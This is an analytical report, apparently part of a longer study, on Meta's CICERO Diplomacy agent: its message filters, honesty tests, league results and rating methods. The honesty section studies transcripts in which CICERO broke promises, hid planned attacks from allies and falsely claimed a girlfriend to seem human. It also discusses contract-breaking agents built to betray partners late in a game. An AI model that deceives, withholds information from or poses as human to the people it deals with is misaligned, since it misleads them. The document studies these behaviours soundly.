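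Showing the model the board made 28 more of the 126 messages consistent with the game state. Adding the intent made only four more consistent, which could easily be chance. The intent's clearest benefit was making 12 more messages consistent with the plan. Even when the model saw only the conversation, about three-quarters of its messages were consistent with the plan, probably because many messages say little about the planned moves.

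The developers also measured perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the messages people wrote. A perplexity of 8 means the model is about as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between eight equally likely options. Perplexity fell from 8.02 to 7.94 when the model was given the game state, and to 7.70 when it was given the intent. This confirms that the model uses the intents, but not that the intents make its messages more persuasive.

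The developers never tested a version of CICERO without intents against people. A team member posting as MetaAI_Official said on Reddit in December 2022 that such an agent would probably frustrate people, who would then be unlikely to cooperate and would soon realise it was an AI. In games against six imitation agents, a version with no intents and no filters scored 35.5%, while the full program scored 32.0%. Against six copies of CICERO, the version without intents or filters scored 14.5%, almost exactly an equal share among seven players.

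We can learn little about intents from those results, because imitation agents respond to the number of messages and CICERO's own copies hardly respond to extra talk. Wongkamjan and colleagues found something similar in games with seven copies of CICERO, three of which could send messages. The best form of communication gained only 0.2 supply centres over sending random messages from old games, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 0.9. The evidence that intents help in games with people therefore comes mainly from the experts' ratings.

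### Filtering out nonsense

Even with an intent, the language model often makes mistakes. It may contradict an earlier message, describe a move that never happened or propose an impossible one. CICERO sent an average of 128 messages per game in the league, and it could lose an ally over a single nonsensical one.

The first defence is a set of 16 classifiers, models that estimate whether a message is genuine or faulty. Training them required many examples of faulty messages, which the developers made from real ones:

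- They swapped the names of places or powers, for example changing "Paris" to "Picardy".
- They removed one to three earlier messages from the conversation, so that a real reply no longer fitted.
- They blanked out half of a message and had a model fill the gaps without seeing the board or the conversation. The result usually sounded plausible but was often wrong.
- They had a weak model complete sentences that began with something like "I moved to the English Channel because", to produce bad explanations.

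Some of the classifiers focus on numbers or on words such as "can't" and "won't". The dialogue model tended to miscount armies and territories by one or two. Relatively few human messages contain numbers, so general training gave the classifiers little practice with such errors.

CICERO rejects a draft if any of the 16 classifiers puts the probability that it is nonsense above that classifier's threshold. Experts marked 96 of 362 test messages as nonsense, and the classifiers caught 83% of those 96.

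The classifiers also reject many good messages. The developers set the thresholds using another 1,448 messages, 348 of them nonsense. With the final settings, the classifiers caught 90% of the nonsense but rejected 63% of all messages. These figures imply that they rejected around 600 of the 1,100 sensible messages, and that about 34 of the 533 or so messages that passed were still nonsense, or about one in 16.

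Rejecting a good draft does little harm if the model can quickly write another. At the rejection rate on the tuning set, CICERO needed an average of 2.7 drafts to find one that passed. In league games, the classifiers rejected 53% of drafts.

The bigger danger is that strict filtering favours bland messages, because a detailed proposal can go wrong in more ways than a reply like "Ok". Brown and colleagues found that the classifiers reduced the median length of messages by 7.3%, but by only 1.7% among messages of at least 30 characters. The classifiers therefore had little bias against longer messages. A simpler filter, which rejected messages containing very unlikely words, reduced length and detail more.

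### Checking a draft against the plan

A message can make sense and still contradict the intent. Suppose CICERO plans to move its army from Paris to Burgundy, but the draft says the army will stay in Paris. To catch this, CICERO uses a model that predicts orders from the conversation, and compares the probability of its own planned orders with and without the draft. If the draft makes those orders noticeably less likely, CICERO rejects it.

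Brown and colleagues tested this check on 1,013 messages from five games that an early version of CICERO had played with people. Experts found that 20 of the messages contradicted their intents. The check caught 13 of these (65%) and also removed about 240 of the other messages (24%). With so few contradictions, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 82%. The developers also used these messages to set the threshold, so the check may perform worse on new ones.

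Most of the rejected messages were therefore consistent with the plan. A Diplomacy expert who reviewed five games between copies of CICERO reached the same conclusion, but thought many of the rejected messages were poor or empty and that the conversation improved without them. In league games, the check removed 19% of drafts.

The check covers only CICERO's own orders for the current turn, so it doesn't test claims about the recipient's moves or about later turns. A message that doesn't mention the planned orders will still pass as long as it doesn't make them look less likely.

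### Avoiding messages that help an opponent

CICERO's own plan is part of every intent, so the language model may generate messages that reveal to an opponent exactly where CICERO is about to attack. Brown and colleagues compare this to announcing in rock-paper-scissors that you will play rock. The value filter removes some of these messages by estimating how each draft would affect CICERO's score.

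CICERO first samples eight drafts. For each one, it adds the draft to the conversation and runs piKL again to predict how the recipient would respond. It then estimates the value of sending draft $m$ to player $j$ as

$$V(m) = \mathbb{E}_{a_j \sim \pi_j^m}\left[u_i(a_i^*, a_j)\right].$$

Here $a_i^*$ is CICERO's planned set of orders, $\pi_j^m$ is the recipient's predicted policy after reading the draft, and $u_i$ is CICERO's expected score. A draft that leads Germany to defend Munich has a low value if CICERO plans to attack there.

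Without piKL, the filter would overvalue messages, because the cloned policy might predict that England would give up a centre for nothing if asked. Such a request gains CICERO little under piKL.

The filter applies only when the best draft is worth at least 0.007 points more than the worst, or at least 1.1 times as much. For scale, an average player scores 0.143 points. The developers chose these limits so that the filter would apply about 15% of the time. When the filter applies, CICERO discards the three lowest-valued drafts and picks one of the others at random. Always choosing the best would restrict the conversation more and rely more on small differences between the estimates.

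In 127 situations, experts compared messages the filter had accepted with ones it had rejected. When they had a preference, they chose the accepted message 62% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

The value filter and the check against the plan can reject opposite kinds of messages. If CICERO is about to attack Germany, a promise of peace makes the planned attack look less likely, so the check against the plan should reject it. A warning of the attack helps Germany defend itself, so the value filter should tend to reject that. The drafts most likely to pass both are vague or about something else, and they can still mislead Germany by leaving out the attack.

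### Simple rules for other problems

The developers added rules for problems that were easy to recognise. CICERO doesn't repeat a message word for word in the same turn. Because one dull message tended to lead to more, CICERO also rejects a message of fewer than 20 characters if it is the first to that player in the turn or follows another message that short.

Another rule blocks about 100 words and phrases, including "timezone", "previous game" and "internet". People on webDiplomacy often chat about their lives, other games and problems with the website, and the language model had learned to invent similar remarks.

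The developers made a separate list of offensive words because ordinary filters would block normal Diplomacy talk, such as a proposal to attack France or a complaint about being stabbed. They extended an existing list by searching the human messages and by prompting the model to produce insults. In a sample of 1,330 unfiltered drafts from the first 15 league games, the rules for short messages rejected 10.0%, those for repetition 3.8% and those for offensive or rude language 0.3%.

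### When to speak, and to whom

CICERO also has to decide whether to send a message at all. It will gain few allies if it seldom writes, but if it writes too much, its conversations stop resembling those in its training data, and it may produce nonsense or reveal that it is a program.

A separate model, the message scheduler, learned from human games how long players waited before writing to a particular person and when they stopped. During play, CICERO runs the scheduler for each of the six other players, and runs it again whenever it exchanges a message with that player. CICERO writes if the scheduler estimates a less than 75% chance that a player in its place would send nothing more. The developers chose this cut-off using 59 messages for which people had judged whether a reply was needed. The scheduler matched those judgments 92% of the time.

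Copying how often people write would have made CICERO too quiet, because the top 5% of players sent almost 2.5 times as many messages per turn as the average. The scheduler also doesn't see the intent, so it can't tell when a plan depends on getting somebody's help. The developers therefore added two rules:

- In the first two years of a game, CICERO tries to write to every player each turn.
- On any turn, it tries to write to a player if its initial plan has either of them supporting or convoying the other's units, or has both of them attacking the same opponent.

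The second rule applied to at least one player on 65.5% of turns after the first two years, but it led to less than 16% of the messages CICERO sent in that period. The scheduler accounted for most of them.

The human data doesn't record when turns began and ended, so it couldn't be used to time messages. The scheduler's times were often too close to the deadline or after it. CICERO therefore ignores the suggested waiting time and sends a message after 15 seconds or the time it takes to plan and write one, whichever is longer.

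Time was a serious constraint in the league, where players had five minutes to negotiate each turn and CICERO took 10 to 30 seconds to write a message. The developers used a separate machine for each of the six conversations. They also let only the recipient's messages interrupt a draft, because interruptions from other players could have kept CICERO from ever finishing one. As a result, a message to England could be slightly out of date if France had just written something important.

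### Errors that got through

Brown and colleagues give an example in which CICERO, playing Austria, contradicts itself in a game with one of the developers. CICERO asks Italy to move its army in Venice to Piedmont and another army from Apulia into Venice, and Italy agrees. Later, CICERO objects to the move to Venice and asks whether Italy is planning to hold there. Italy points out that the move was CICERO's idea. The check against the plan isn't designed to catch this contradiction, since it covers only CICERO's own orders. The nonsense classifiers were the only remaining filter, and they failed to detect it.

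CICERO also reproduced errors from its training data. Masculine pronouns made up 75% of the pronouns the developers counted in the human messages, and feminine pronouns made up 1%. CICERO likewise overused "he" and "him" and could misgender other players.

Another limit is that intents describe only moves. An intent can specify that England should support France into Burgundy, but not that CICERO should explain why this is good for England, ask what Germany has offered or reveal information to win trust. The language model can do all of these things because people do them in the training data, but the planner doesn't control when the model does them or what reasons it gives.

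Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that the time pressure in the league made other players less likely to notice CICERO's mistakes, especially since people sometimes make similar ones. They expect longer negotiations to be harder for an agent like CICERO, because players then discuss their plans in more detail.

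## Checking whether an agent keeps its word

CICERO's developers built it to write messages that match its current plan, and they described it as honest. Critics who later read its games called it a liar. Part of the disagreement is about what honesty requires, so it helps to split the question into four tests that an agent can pass or fail separately:

- Message-plan consistency: what the agent says about its moves matches its plan when it sends the message.
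- Promise-keeping: the orders it finally submits match what it said.
- Truthfulness: it says nothing about other matters, such as what a third player told it, that its own information contradicts.
- Candour: it doesn't mislead another player by keeping quiet.

Suppose that England has an army in Belgium and asks whether France is heading for the English Channel. France replies that its fleet in Brest is going to the Mid-Atlantic, and adds that Germany hasn't written this turn. Whether this invented reply is honest depends on what else is true:

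| What France does | Message-plan consistency | Promise-keeping | Truthfulness | Candour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans the move to the Mid-Atlantic and makes it | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Means what it says, but gets a German offer seconds before the deadline and enters the Channel | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Plans to enter the Channel, then thinks better of it and goes to the Mid-Atlantic | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
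| Moves as planned, but had in fact heard from Germany | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Moves as planned, but also supports a German attack on Belgium that the two agreed last year | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |

If the German offer in the second row had arrived a few minutes earlier, France could have told England about its new plan, and saying nothing would have been a failure of candour too.

The truthfulness test depends on the agent's own information because an honest mistake isn't a lie. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) defines lying as using verbal falsehoods to deceive. It can be hard to tell whether any part of a program holds the information that would make its statement a lie.

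### What CICERO's design guarantees

CICERO's design helps most with keeping its messages consistent with its plan. The planner settles on a single set of orders for CICERO, and the language model bases its messages on those orders. Bakhtin and colleagues say this design choice maximises CICERO's honesty.

The way CICERO's developers labelled the training messages also helps. If they had labelled lying players' messages with the orders those players actually gave, the language model would have learned to deny an attack whenever it was planning one. They tried instead to label each message with the orders it suggests, so the model should learn to write peaceful messages when the plan is peaceful.

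Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not to Lie* goes too far in reporting that CICERO's creators removed its ability to lie. The language model can still write messages that contradict CICERO's intent, and the check for such contradictions misses some of them. Messages are also tied to the planner's decisions only for the current turn. The later orders in an intent come from a model that imitates people, so if CICERO promises to stay out of Galicia next year, its planner hasn't decided to do so.

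CICERO's design doesn't guarantee that it will keep its promises. It replans after every message and plays its latest plan. An earlier promise affects that plan only as part of the conversation, and the rule for choosing orders gives the promise little weight. CICERO can therefore promise peace sincerely and then attack on the same turn. Its rules about when to send messages don't require it to tell the other player that the plan has changed.

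The language model's input includes all six of CICERO's conversations, so it has the information to report accurately what Germany said. But an intent contains only moves, so the nonsense classifiers are the main protection against false statements about anything else.

CICERO fails the candour test by design. Its value filter discards some messages that would give its plans away, and *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* points out that it can also leave out parts of its plan or not write to a player at all. This is the least surprising of its failures, since few people would expect a Diplomacy player to announce an attack.

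### The disputed transcripts

Bakhtin and colleagues concluded that they had made CICERO "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Mike Lewis, one of the developers, wrote that it was designed never to backstab intentionally and that its messages matched its plans at the time, but that it sometimes changed those plans later. By his account, CICERO could therefore break promises that had matched its plans when it made them.

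Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, examined CICERO's game transcripts and called it "an expert liar". They define deception as systematically inducing false beliefs to achieve some outcome other than saying what is true. By this definition, a program whose behaviour fits that pattern can deceive without having beliefs or intentions. They also say that honest commitment requires being honest when making a commitment and then upholding it. These requirements correspond to message-plan consistency and promise-keeping. They interpret Lewis as saying that CICERO would never attack its allies, which is more than he claimed.

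In their most serious example, CICERO played France and people played England and Germany. CICERO first arranged with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England that it would defend England there if anyone attacked. Finally, it told Germany to go ahead, remarking that England thought it had French support.

Park and colleagues argue that CICERO can't have changed its mind, because it made the plan with Germany before it promised England anything. This would be strong evidence against a person, but it is weaker against CICERO, which computes a new plan after every message. Its earlier agreement with Germany influences the new plan but doesn't determine it. *We need to talk about Cicero*, an essay that largely sides with Park and colleagues, accepts that each message could technically have matched CICERO's plan at that moment, if the plan switched to helping England and then back again.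 The essay calls this an absurd way to think about deception, since England is misled just as badly either way.

The reassurance may also have been a language-model error. Human players often reassure a victim before attacking, and the language model was trained on their messages. It may have written the reassurance despite a hostile plan, and the check for contradictions may have missed it. The value filter could even have favoured such a draft, because it estimates how well the recipient's likely response would suit CICERO's planned orders.

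We would need a record of CICERO's intents at each message to choose between these explanations. The messages do show that CICERO wasn't candid with England. It told Germany that England was relying on French support, but didn't tell England that the support wasn't coming. This also fits Park and colleagues' definition of deception if it is part of a pattern. But they call this case "premeditated deception", which suggests that CICERO planned a false promise, and its planner chooses only orders.

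Gwern, a blogger quoted in *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*, argues that this isn't much reassurance, because honesty is a property of the whole system. If training had taught CICERO that certain sincere statements tend to lead to profitable betrayals, it could favour those statements without any part of it planning to deceive. This is possible in principle, but CICERO's self-play involved no messages, so its value function couldn't learn what particular statements lead to. The value filter does choose between messages, but based only on the current turn.

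Park and colleagues' other examples are easier to explain:

- In the same game, CICERO agreed with England to create a demilitarised zone, an area that both would keep their units out of, and soon afterwards proposed to Germany that they attack England. This looks like a change of plan, and Park and colleagues themselves class it as betrayal rather than premeditated deception. The agreement may also have had little planning behind it, since such zones usually last for several turns.
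- As Austria, CICERO attacked Russia after a non-aggression agreement. When the player asked why, CICERO said it had expected Russia to attack first. This is a broken promise, but nothing in the exchange shows that CICERO was planning the attack when it made the agreement. The explanation isn't good evidence either way. It could be true, since the planner does predict other players' attacks, but the planner doesn't give the language model its reasons. Bakhtin and colleagues say that the model had little ability to explain the reasoning behind complicated moves.
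- After a ten-minute technical failure, a player asked CICERO where it had been, and it said it was on the phone with its girlfriend. This is plainly false, but it is most likely a language-model error, one of the invented personal remarks that the developers' list of blocked phrases was meant to stop.

Park and colleagues suggest that the girlfriend message may have helped CICERO by making it seem human, which could be true even if the message was an accident. The developers did not tell players which games included an AI until after the experiment, partly because some people in earlier no-press games had tried to identify the agent in order to attack it.

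The developers gave their most detailed defence before the survey, in the Reddit discussion of December 2022. MetaAI_Official wrote that CICERO doesn't always follow through on what it has discussed, but doesn't intentionally lie to mislead opponents. Andrew Goff, a three-time Diplomacy world champion who worked on CICERO, added that it only ever "lied" by accident. He said the team could see that it meant its messages when it sent them and changed its plan later. Goff's account is relevant evidence because he had seen the plans as well as the messages, but he gave no figures and wasn't responding to these transcripts.

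When Agence France-Presse asked Meta about the survey, the company didn't contest the claims of deception, according to the Taipei Times (2024). Meta replied that CICERO was purely a research project, with models trained only to play Diplomacy.

The transcripts are therefore good evidence that CICERO broke promises and misled people, but much weaker evidence that it planned to. Wongkamjan and colleagues, who ran their own games with CICERO, also list consistency between communication and actions among the things an agent still needs in order to master Diplomacy.

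### Why honesty can pay

*Should I Trust You?* (2025) notes that deception in Diplomacy works only if the victim doesn't detect it. A player's lie about their own orders can stay hidden only until everybody reveals their orders at the end of the turn. After that, the liar may have to negotiate with the same players for years of the game.

A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose that a betrayal gains $g$ points immediately but ends a partnership that would have been worth $c$ points on each of the $n$ turns that remain afterwards. The betrayal pays only if

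$$g > nc.$$

If a betrayal gains 0.06, as in the earlier example of Austria and Germany, and the partnership is worth 0.01 a turn, betraying the partner is worthwhile only when five or fewer turns remain. CICERO's league games lasted eight years, with two rounds of negotiation a year, so by this calculation a player should keep its word for most of the game. Retaliation by the victim, or distrust from players who saw the betrayal, would make honesty even more valuable.

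MetaAI_Official wrote that the best players lie very rarely because lying destroys trust. Goff said that CICERO got clearly better results when it was honest and worked with its allies over the long term. *We need to talk about Cicero* argues instead that a player who occasionally deceives will do better than one who never does, and cites CICERO's success as evidence. But an agent can win despite breaking its promises, and neither side compares an honest version of the agent with a deceptive one.

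CICERO couldn't make this calculation. It could estimate $g$, but it considered messages only for the current turn, so it couldn't estimate how much of the future cooperation depended on the other player's trust. Self-play couldn't teach it this either, because the players exchanged no messages and so made no explicit promises they could break.

CICERO's developers therefore built in the consistency between its messages and its plans; CICERO had not learned that consistency was worthwhile. Adam Lerer, another developer, said they abandoned deception partly because CICERO was not very good at estimating how much a particular lie would damage later cooperation. An agent that could estimate this might lie less often, but it would also be better at recognising when a lie would benefit it overall.

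### What happens when agents punish broken promises

In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) tested how broken promises affect cooperation between agents that negotiate without ordinary language. They let agents trained for no-press Diplomacy agree on contracts, which limit what each of two players may do on the next turn. One version offered only a peace contract, which forbids attacks on the other player's units and centres. In the other, the agents proposed exact orders for both players, and a contract took effect only if both chose it.

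The agents decided what to propose by simulating the next turn under different contracts. They looked for contracts close to the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two players' gains over having no deal:

$$(V_i^D - V_i^0)(V_j^D - V_j^0).$$

$V_i^D$ is player $i$'s expected result with contract $D$, and $V_i^0$ is its expected result without a contract. If a contract gives nearly all the benefit to one side, the product is small, and the other side would have little reason to accept the contract.

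When contracts were binding, agents that could negotiate won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that couldn't, using contracts with exact orders. With peace contracts, they won up to 56% more often. Kramár and colleagues then made the contracts non-binding and compared several kinds of agent, running 10,000 games for each combination:

| Agent | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline Negotiator | Keeps every contract | Loses its advantage when others break contracts |
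| Simple Deviator | Agrees to contracts, then chooses its orders as if they didn't exist | Wins significantly more often than Baseline Negotiators |
| Conditional Deviator | Assumes its partner will keep the contract and looks for the best response | Wins two or three times as often as Baseline Negotiators |
| Binary Negotiator | Refuses to negotiate again with an agent that has broken a contract | Greatly reduces the Conditional Deviator's advantage or beats it |
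| Sanctioning Agent | Also tries to reduce the contract-breaker's chance of winning | Beats Conditional Deviators when Sanctioning Agents are in the majority |

After another player breaks a contract, a Sanctioning Agent chooses its moves to maximise $V_i - \alpha V_j$, where $V_i$ is its own estimated chance of winning and $V_j$ is the contract-breaker's. In the experiments, $\alpha$ was 1, so the agent gave equal weight to reducing the other player's chance and improving its own. It kept its own contracts throughout.

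The Simple Deviator breaks a contract whenever its usual way of choosing orders selects ones that violate it. Like CICERO, it does not consider how the other player will later react to the broken promise, but CICERO's conversations do influence its plans.

Kramár and colleagues also built the Learned Deviator, an agent that keeps all its contracts until the immediate gain from breaking one is above a threshold and the other players' ability to retaliate is below another. They tuned both thresholds for games against six Sanctioning Agents. With the best settings for peace contracts, the Learned Deviator kept 99.8% of its contracts and won only 1.7% more often than the Sanctioning Agents. In games where it broke a contract, it first did so on turn 82 of 101, on average, and won 53.1% of those games.

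Punishment made nearly all of the agreements reliable. But a promise-keeping rate can be misleading. The Learned Deviator kept almost every contract, yet followed a rule for betraying its partners once they could do little about it. Kramár and colleagues note that people sometimes play Diplomacy this way too.

Agents may stop punishing broken contracts if they keep learning. Punishing others hurts an agent's own results when many agents break contracts, so it could do better by leaving the punishment to others or by starting to break contracts itself. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of Sanctioning Agents was close to an equilibrium but not fully stable.

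Broken promises are also much easier to identify with the contracts used in these experiments than in conversation. An agent can check at once whether its partner's orders match the contract, whereas a person may have to decide whether a vague message was a promise at all. The experiments involved no people, and they tested promise-keeping but not truthfulness or candour.

Kramár and colleagues suggest that playing repeatedly against the same opponents, or tracking how they behaved in earlier games, could give agents more reason to cooperate. In CICERO's league, players couldn't see each other's usernames during a game, so they had little chance to use reputations from earlier games.

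## Measuring playing strength against people

CICERO's developers based their claim of human-level play on 40 games in an online league. Such a claim is hard to check in Diplomacy, because most games end without an outright winner and a player's result depends heavily on how the other six players treat each other.

### Scoring a game that nobody wins

The league's scoring system, which squares each player's number of centres, is called sum-of-squares. Unless somebody wins outright, the formula in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) gives player $i$, who holds $C_i$ centres, a score of

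$$\frac{C_i^2}{\sum_j C_j^2}.$$

If a game ends with the 34 centres split 12, 8, 6, 4, 4, 0 and 0, the squares add up to 276, so the leader scores 144/276, or 52.2%.

| Centres | 12 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all centres | 35.3% | 23.5% | 17.6% | 11.8% | 11.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Score | 52.2% | 23.2% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 5.8% | 0% | 0% |

Squaring favours the leader and makes each player's score depend on how the others divide the remaining centres. Eight centres score 23.2% here, but they would score 31.7% if the other players held 6, 6, 5, 5, 4 and 0. The strongest rival is therefore often the best target for an attack. Taking one more centre raises the leader's score to 59.1% if the centre comes from the player with eight, but only to 57.5% if it comes from a player with four.

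The rule for outright wins can change scores abruptly. When the last three players hold 17, 10 and 7 centres, they score 66%, 23% and 11%. If the weakest player then leaves one centre undefended, perhaps out of spite, and the leader takes it, the leader scores 100% and the other two get nothing, so a player can lose its whole score without making a mistake.

### CICERO's league results

The league ran on webDiplomacy in a fast format called blitz. Negotiations lasted five minutes so that players could finish a game within two hours, and games ended after the game year 1908 if nobody had won. CICERO played 40 games against 82 people between 19 August and 13 October 2022. Bakhtin and colleagues report that its average score was 25.8%, while its opponents averaged 12.4%.

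CICERO's average score of 25.8% was more than double its opponents' average, a comparison made in both the paper and Meta AI's publicity. The comparison is correct but adds no information, because the seven scores in a game always add up to 100%. If CICERO averages 25.8%, the other six players must average $(100 - 25.8)/6 \approx 12.4\%$, and any player who averages more than 25% has more than double the average of its opponents. A more natural comparison is with an equal share of 14.3%, and CICERO scored 1.8 times that.

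The developers' other headline was that CICERO ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. They also published every player's average, so we can check how much this depends on the cut-off:

| Minimum number of games | Participants, including CICERO | CICERO's place | Top share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83 | 10th | 12% |
| 2 | 46 | 4th | 9% |
| 3 | 34 | 3rd | 9% |
| 5 | 19 | 2nd | 11% |

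CICERO's ranking depends very little on the minimum number of games a player must have played to be counted. Nine people had a higher average score than CICERO, but six of them had played only one game, so it was reasonable to leave them out.

CICERO also won a tournament of eight games and 21 participants within the league. This is weaker evidence because the scoring favoured people who played more. Each participant could play up to six games, and the organisers ranked them by the average of their best three. If scores followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20 points, the best three of six games would average about 14 points above a player's true level, while someone who played only three games would get no boost. This is a rough estimate, since real Diplomacy scores aren't normally distributed. Only six of the 21 participants played at least five games.

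### How much could be luck

Scores from a single game can vary widely. Among the 37 people who played only one game, scores ranged from 0% to 49%, and 13 people scored 0%. The average was 11%, with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points.

Stronger players' scores probably vary more, because they have more good results to mix with the bad ones. In the developers' simulated games, the version of CICERO with a value function trained only on human games scored 25.8%, with a reported margin of 1.5 points over 280 games. This happened to match CICERO's score in the league. If the margin is one standard error, as in the team's work on no-press Diplomacy, the standard deviation of a single game was about $1.5 \times \sqrt{280} \approx 25$ points. The same calculation for the full CICERO gives 28 points.

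The league's game records would give a direct figure. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Diplomacy Cicero and Diplodocus*, a copy of the documentation for CICERO's code, Meta released files of the games CICERO played.

With a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error of CICERO's average over 40 games is

$$\frac{25}{\sqrt{40}} \approx 4.0 \text{ points},$$

which gives a 95% interval of roughly 18% to 34%. Even with a standard deviation of 30 points, the interval would start at about 16.5%, still above an equal share. It is therefore very likely that CICERO was better than its average opponent.

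CICERO's exact rank is much less certain. If it had scored 18%, it would have come tenth among the 46 participants with more than one game, and seventh among the 19 with at least five. The only person with five or more games who beat CICERO's average scored 35.1% over 11 games. The standard error of that person's average would be about 7.5 percentage points, so we can't tell from a nine-point gap which of the two was the stronger player.

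These intervals also assume that the games were independent, which was not entirely true because 18 people who each played at least five games filled 129 of the 240 human seats. The intervals account for luck in games against this group of players, but not for how CICERO's results might change against a different group.

### Ratings made for other games

An average score takes no account of how strong the opponents were. Rating systems try to correct for this. The best known is Elo, which Arpad Elo developed for chess. It gives each player a number, $r$, and predicts that player $i$ will beat player $j$ with probability

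$$\hat{p}_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(r_j - r_i)/400}}.$$

A player rated 100 points above an opponent should therefore win about 64% of the time.

To use Elo for Diplomacy, one can treat each game as 21 separate matches, one for each pair of players. This loses a lot of information, because finishing with 12 centres against 11 counts the same as finishing with 12 against none. The 21 results also aren't independent. When two allies do well together, each beats the other five players, and Elo counts this as ten separate wins.

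Elo has other weaknesses that don't depend on the number of players. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) points out that Elo can't represent cycles, in which A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C and C tends to beat A. Its predictions can also be wrong when a population contains many similar players. In the paper's example, A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time and A beats C 90% of the time. If the population contains ten copies of B, Elo predicts that A will beat C only 63% of the time. This matters for Diplomacy because researchers often test one program against six copies of another.

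*PandaSkill* (2025) describes Microsoft's TrueSkill as a system that updates ratings after every game and works with many players or teams. *Skill Issues* (2024) explains that Microsoft designed it to match players in online video games, and that it predicted results in test data from the shooter Halo 2 much better than Elo did. In those games, a player can't usually win by persuading an opponent to help.

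Gray and colleagues needed ratings to decide whose moves their no-press program should learn from. They tried a simpler method, which looks at every pair of players in a game and finds the ratings $s$ that minimise

$$\sum_{(i,j)} -\log \sigma(s_i - s_j) + \lambda |s|_2.$$

In each pair $(i,j)$, player $i$ did better than player $j$. The function $\sigma$ turns the difference between their ratings into a probability, so the first term is small when the ratings predict the results well. The second term keeps ratings from becoming extreme when a player has few games. Gray and colleagues found the resulting ratings more plausible than those from Elo or TrueSkill, but that judgement doesn't measure how much better the method predicts new games.

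*Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (Lanctot et al., 2024) treats each game as a vote that ranks its seven players. On 31,049 human games from webDiplomacy, voting methods predicted results better than Elo, but still poorly. The best of them put an average of 8.34 of the 21 pairs of players in each game in the wrong order, while guessing would get about 10.5 wrong if nobody tied. The predictions are poor partly because the data is very sparse, with about four games per player on average, and probably also because luck plays a large role in a single game.

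### Adjusting for the country

A rating can also predict each player's share of the score directly, which suits Diplomacy better than a set of two-player matches. The ranking in the 2022 no-press tournament worked this way. It gave each person or program a rating $r$ and each country an advantage $b$, and predicted that player $i$ would get a share of

$$\frac{10^{(r_i + b_i)/400}}{\sum_j 10^{(r_j + b_j)/400}}.$$

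The countries are far from equal. In the tournament games, France had an estimated advantage of 59 points and England a disadvantage of 43, with the other five countries in between. For seven equally good players, the formula would predict about 20% for France and 11% for England. These estimates come from only 200 games, and negotiation could change them, for instance if players ally against a country they think is too strong.

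The difference between playing France and playing England is worth about nine points in a single game. Over 40 games with randomly assigned countries, such differences mostly cancel out and would typically shift a player's average by about half a point, so lucky assignments are unlikely to explain much of CICERO's score.

The same formula shows a small bias in the league ranking. The published averages for people cover only their games with CICERO, so every person had to face CICERO, while CICERO never had to face a copy of itself. If we give each ordinary opponent a strength of 1, CICERO needs a strength of about 2.09 to average 25.8%, since $2.09 / (2.09 + 6) \approx 0.258$. A person who was exactly as strong as CICERO would face CICERO and five ordinary players, and could expect

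$$\frac{2.09}{2 \times 2.09 + 5} \approx 22.8\%.$$

The ranking therefore disadvantages a person of CICERO's strength by about three points. This could affect CICERO's place, because the next person with at least five games averaged 24.5%.

### Who was playing, and at what speed

A Diplomacy score only means something relative to the opponents, so we need to know how good the 82 people in the league were.

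The league's players seem to have varied in skill. MetaAI_Official wrote in the December 2022 Reddit discussion that active members of the online Diplomacy community had designed the league, and that it included both new players and people who had done well in other tournaments. One participant agreed that the range of skill was wide, but replied that the league was a very new and niche format without anybody whom Diplomacy players would consider a top player. The same participant claimed to be a poor player but to have done better than CICERO in two games out of three, which isn't surprising given how much luck each game involves.

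The published averages suggest that some opponents were fairly weak. The 18 people who played at least five games averaged 14.4% in their games with CICERO, and the other 64 averaged 10.0%. If we use these averages as measures of strength, CICERO would score about $25.8 / (25.8 + 6 \times 14.4) \approx 23\%$ against six regular players, so weak occasional players probably explain only a small part of its lead. However, the regulars weren't necessarily experts, and the league results don't show how CICERO would do against the best players in the world.

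The format also gave CICERO an advantage in speed, because it could hold its six conversations in parallel while a person had to read and answer six people one at a time. Players in the Online Diplomacy Championship usually have a day or two for each turn, which would remove most of that advantage and give them time to compare what CICERO had told each of them.

The fixed end date also changes how people play, because nobody can retaliate after a betrayal on the last turn. To address this, the organisers of the no-press tournament ended games at random from 1909 onwards, after telling players the odds. A program that plays well to a known deadline might do worse in games where it has to keep its allies indefinitely.

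Even a precise score would measure only the program as a whole. Wongkamjan and colleagues note that the league left it unclear how much of CICERO's success came from its language and how much from its strategy.

### Why nobody told the players

Bakhtin and colleagues give two reasons for not telling the league players about the AI until afterwards. They wanted to find out whether CICERO could pass as a person, and they expected its strength would be hard to measure fairly if players knew. Earlier research had found that people behave differently towards programs than towards other people. Players who knew they were in a comparison between humans and AI might also have gone out of their way to help or attack the program.

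Players' dislike of a program is a bigger problem in Diplomacy than in chess. A chess player who dislikes a program can only try to beat it, which they would do anyway. In Diplomacy, the six human players can agree to eliminate the program first, and hardly any player could survive that, however skilled. The result would then reflect the players' attitude toward the program more than its strength.

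The secrecy was only partial, since webDiplomacy tells its users that it takes part in AI research and that some game modes include AI players. When the developers told the league players about CICERO after the experiment, they also gave them a way to get in touch and asked for permission to publish their conversations. Asking permission protected the players' messages, but anyone who would have refused to take part had already played. The harm from a few board games is presumably small, but that argument would be much weaker for an experiment in which people negotiated over money or shared personal problems.

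In the no-press tournament, the organisers took a middle option and told people that each game included one AI, but not which player it was. This works fairly well when players can't talk. If they could exchange messages, they would probably spend some of their five minutes asking each other test questions, and they might attack a person who happened to write stiffly. The AI's score would then depend partly on how human its messages seemed.

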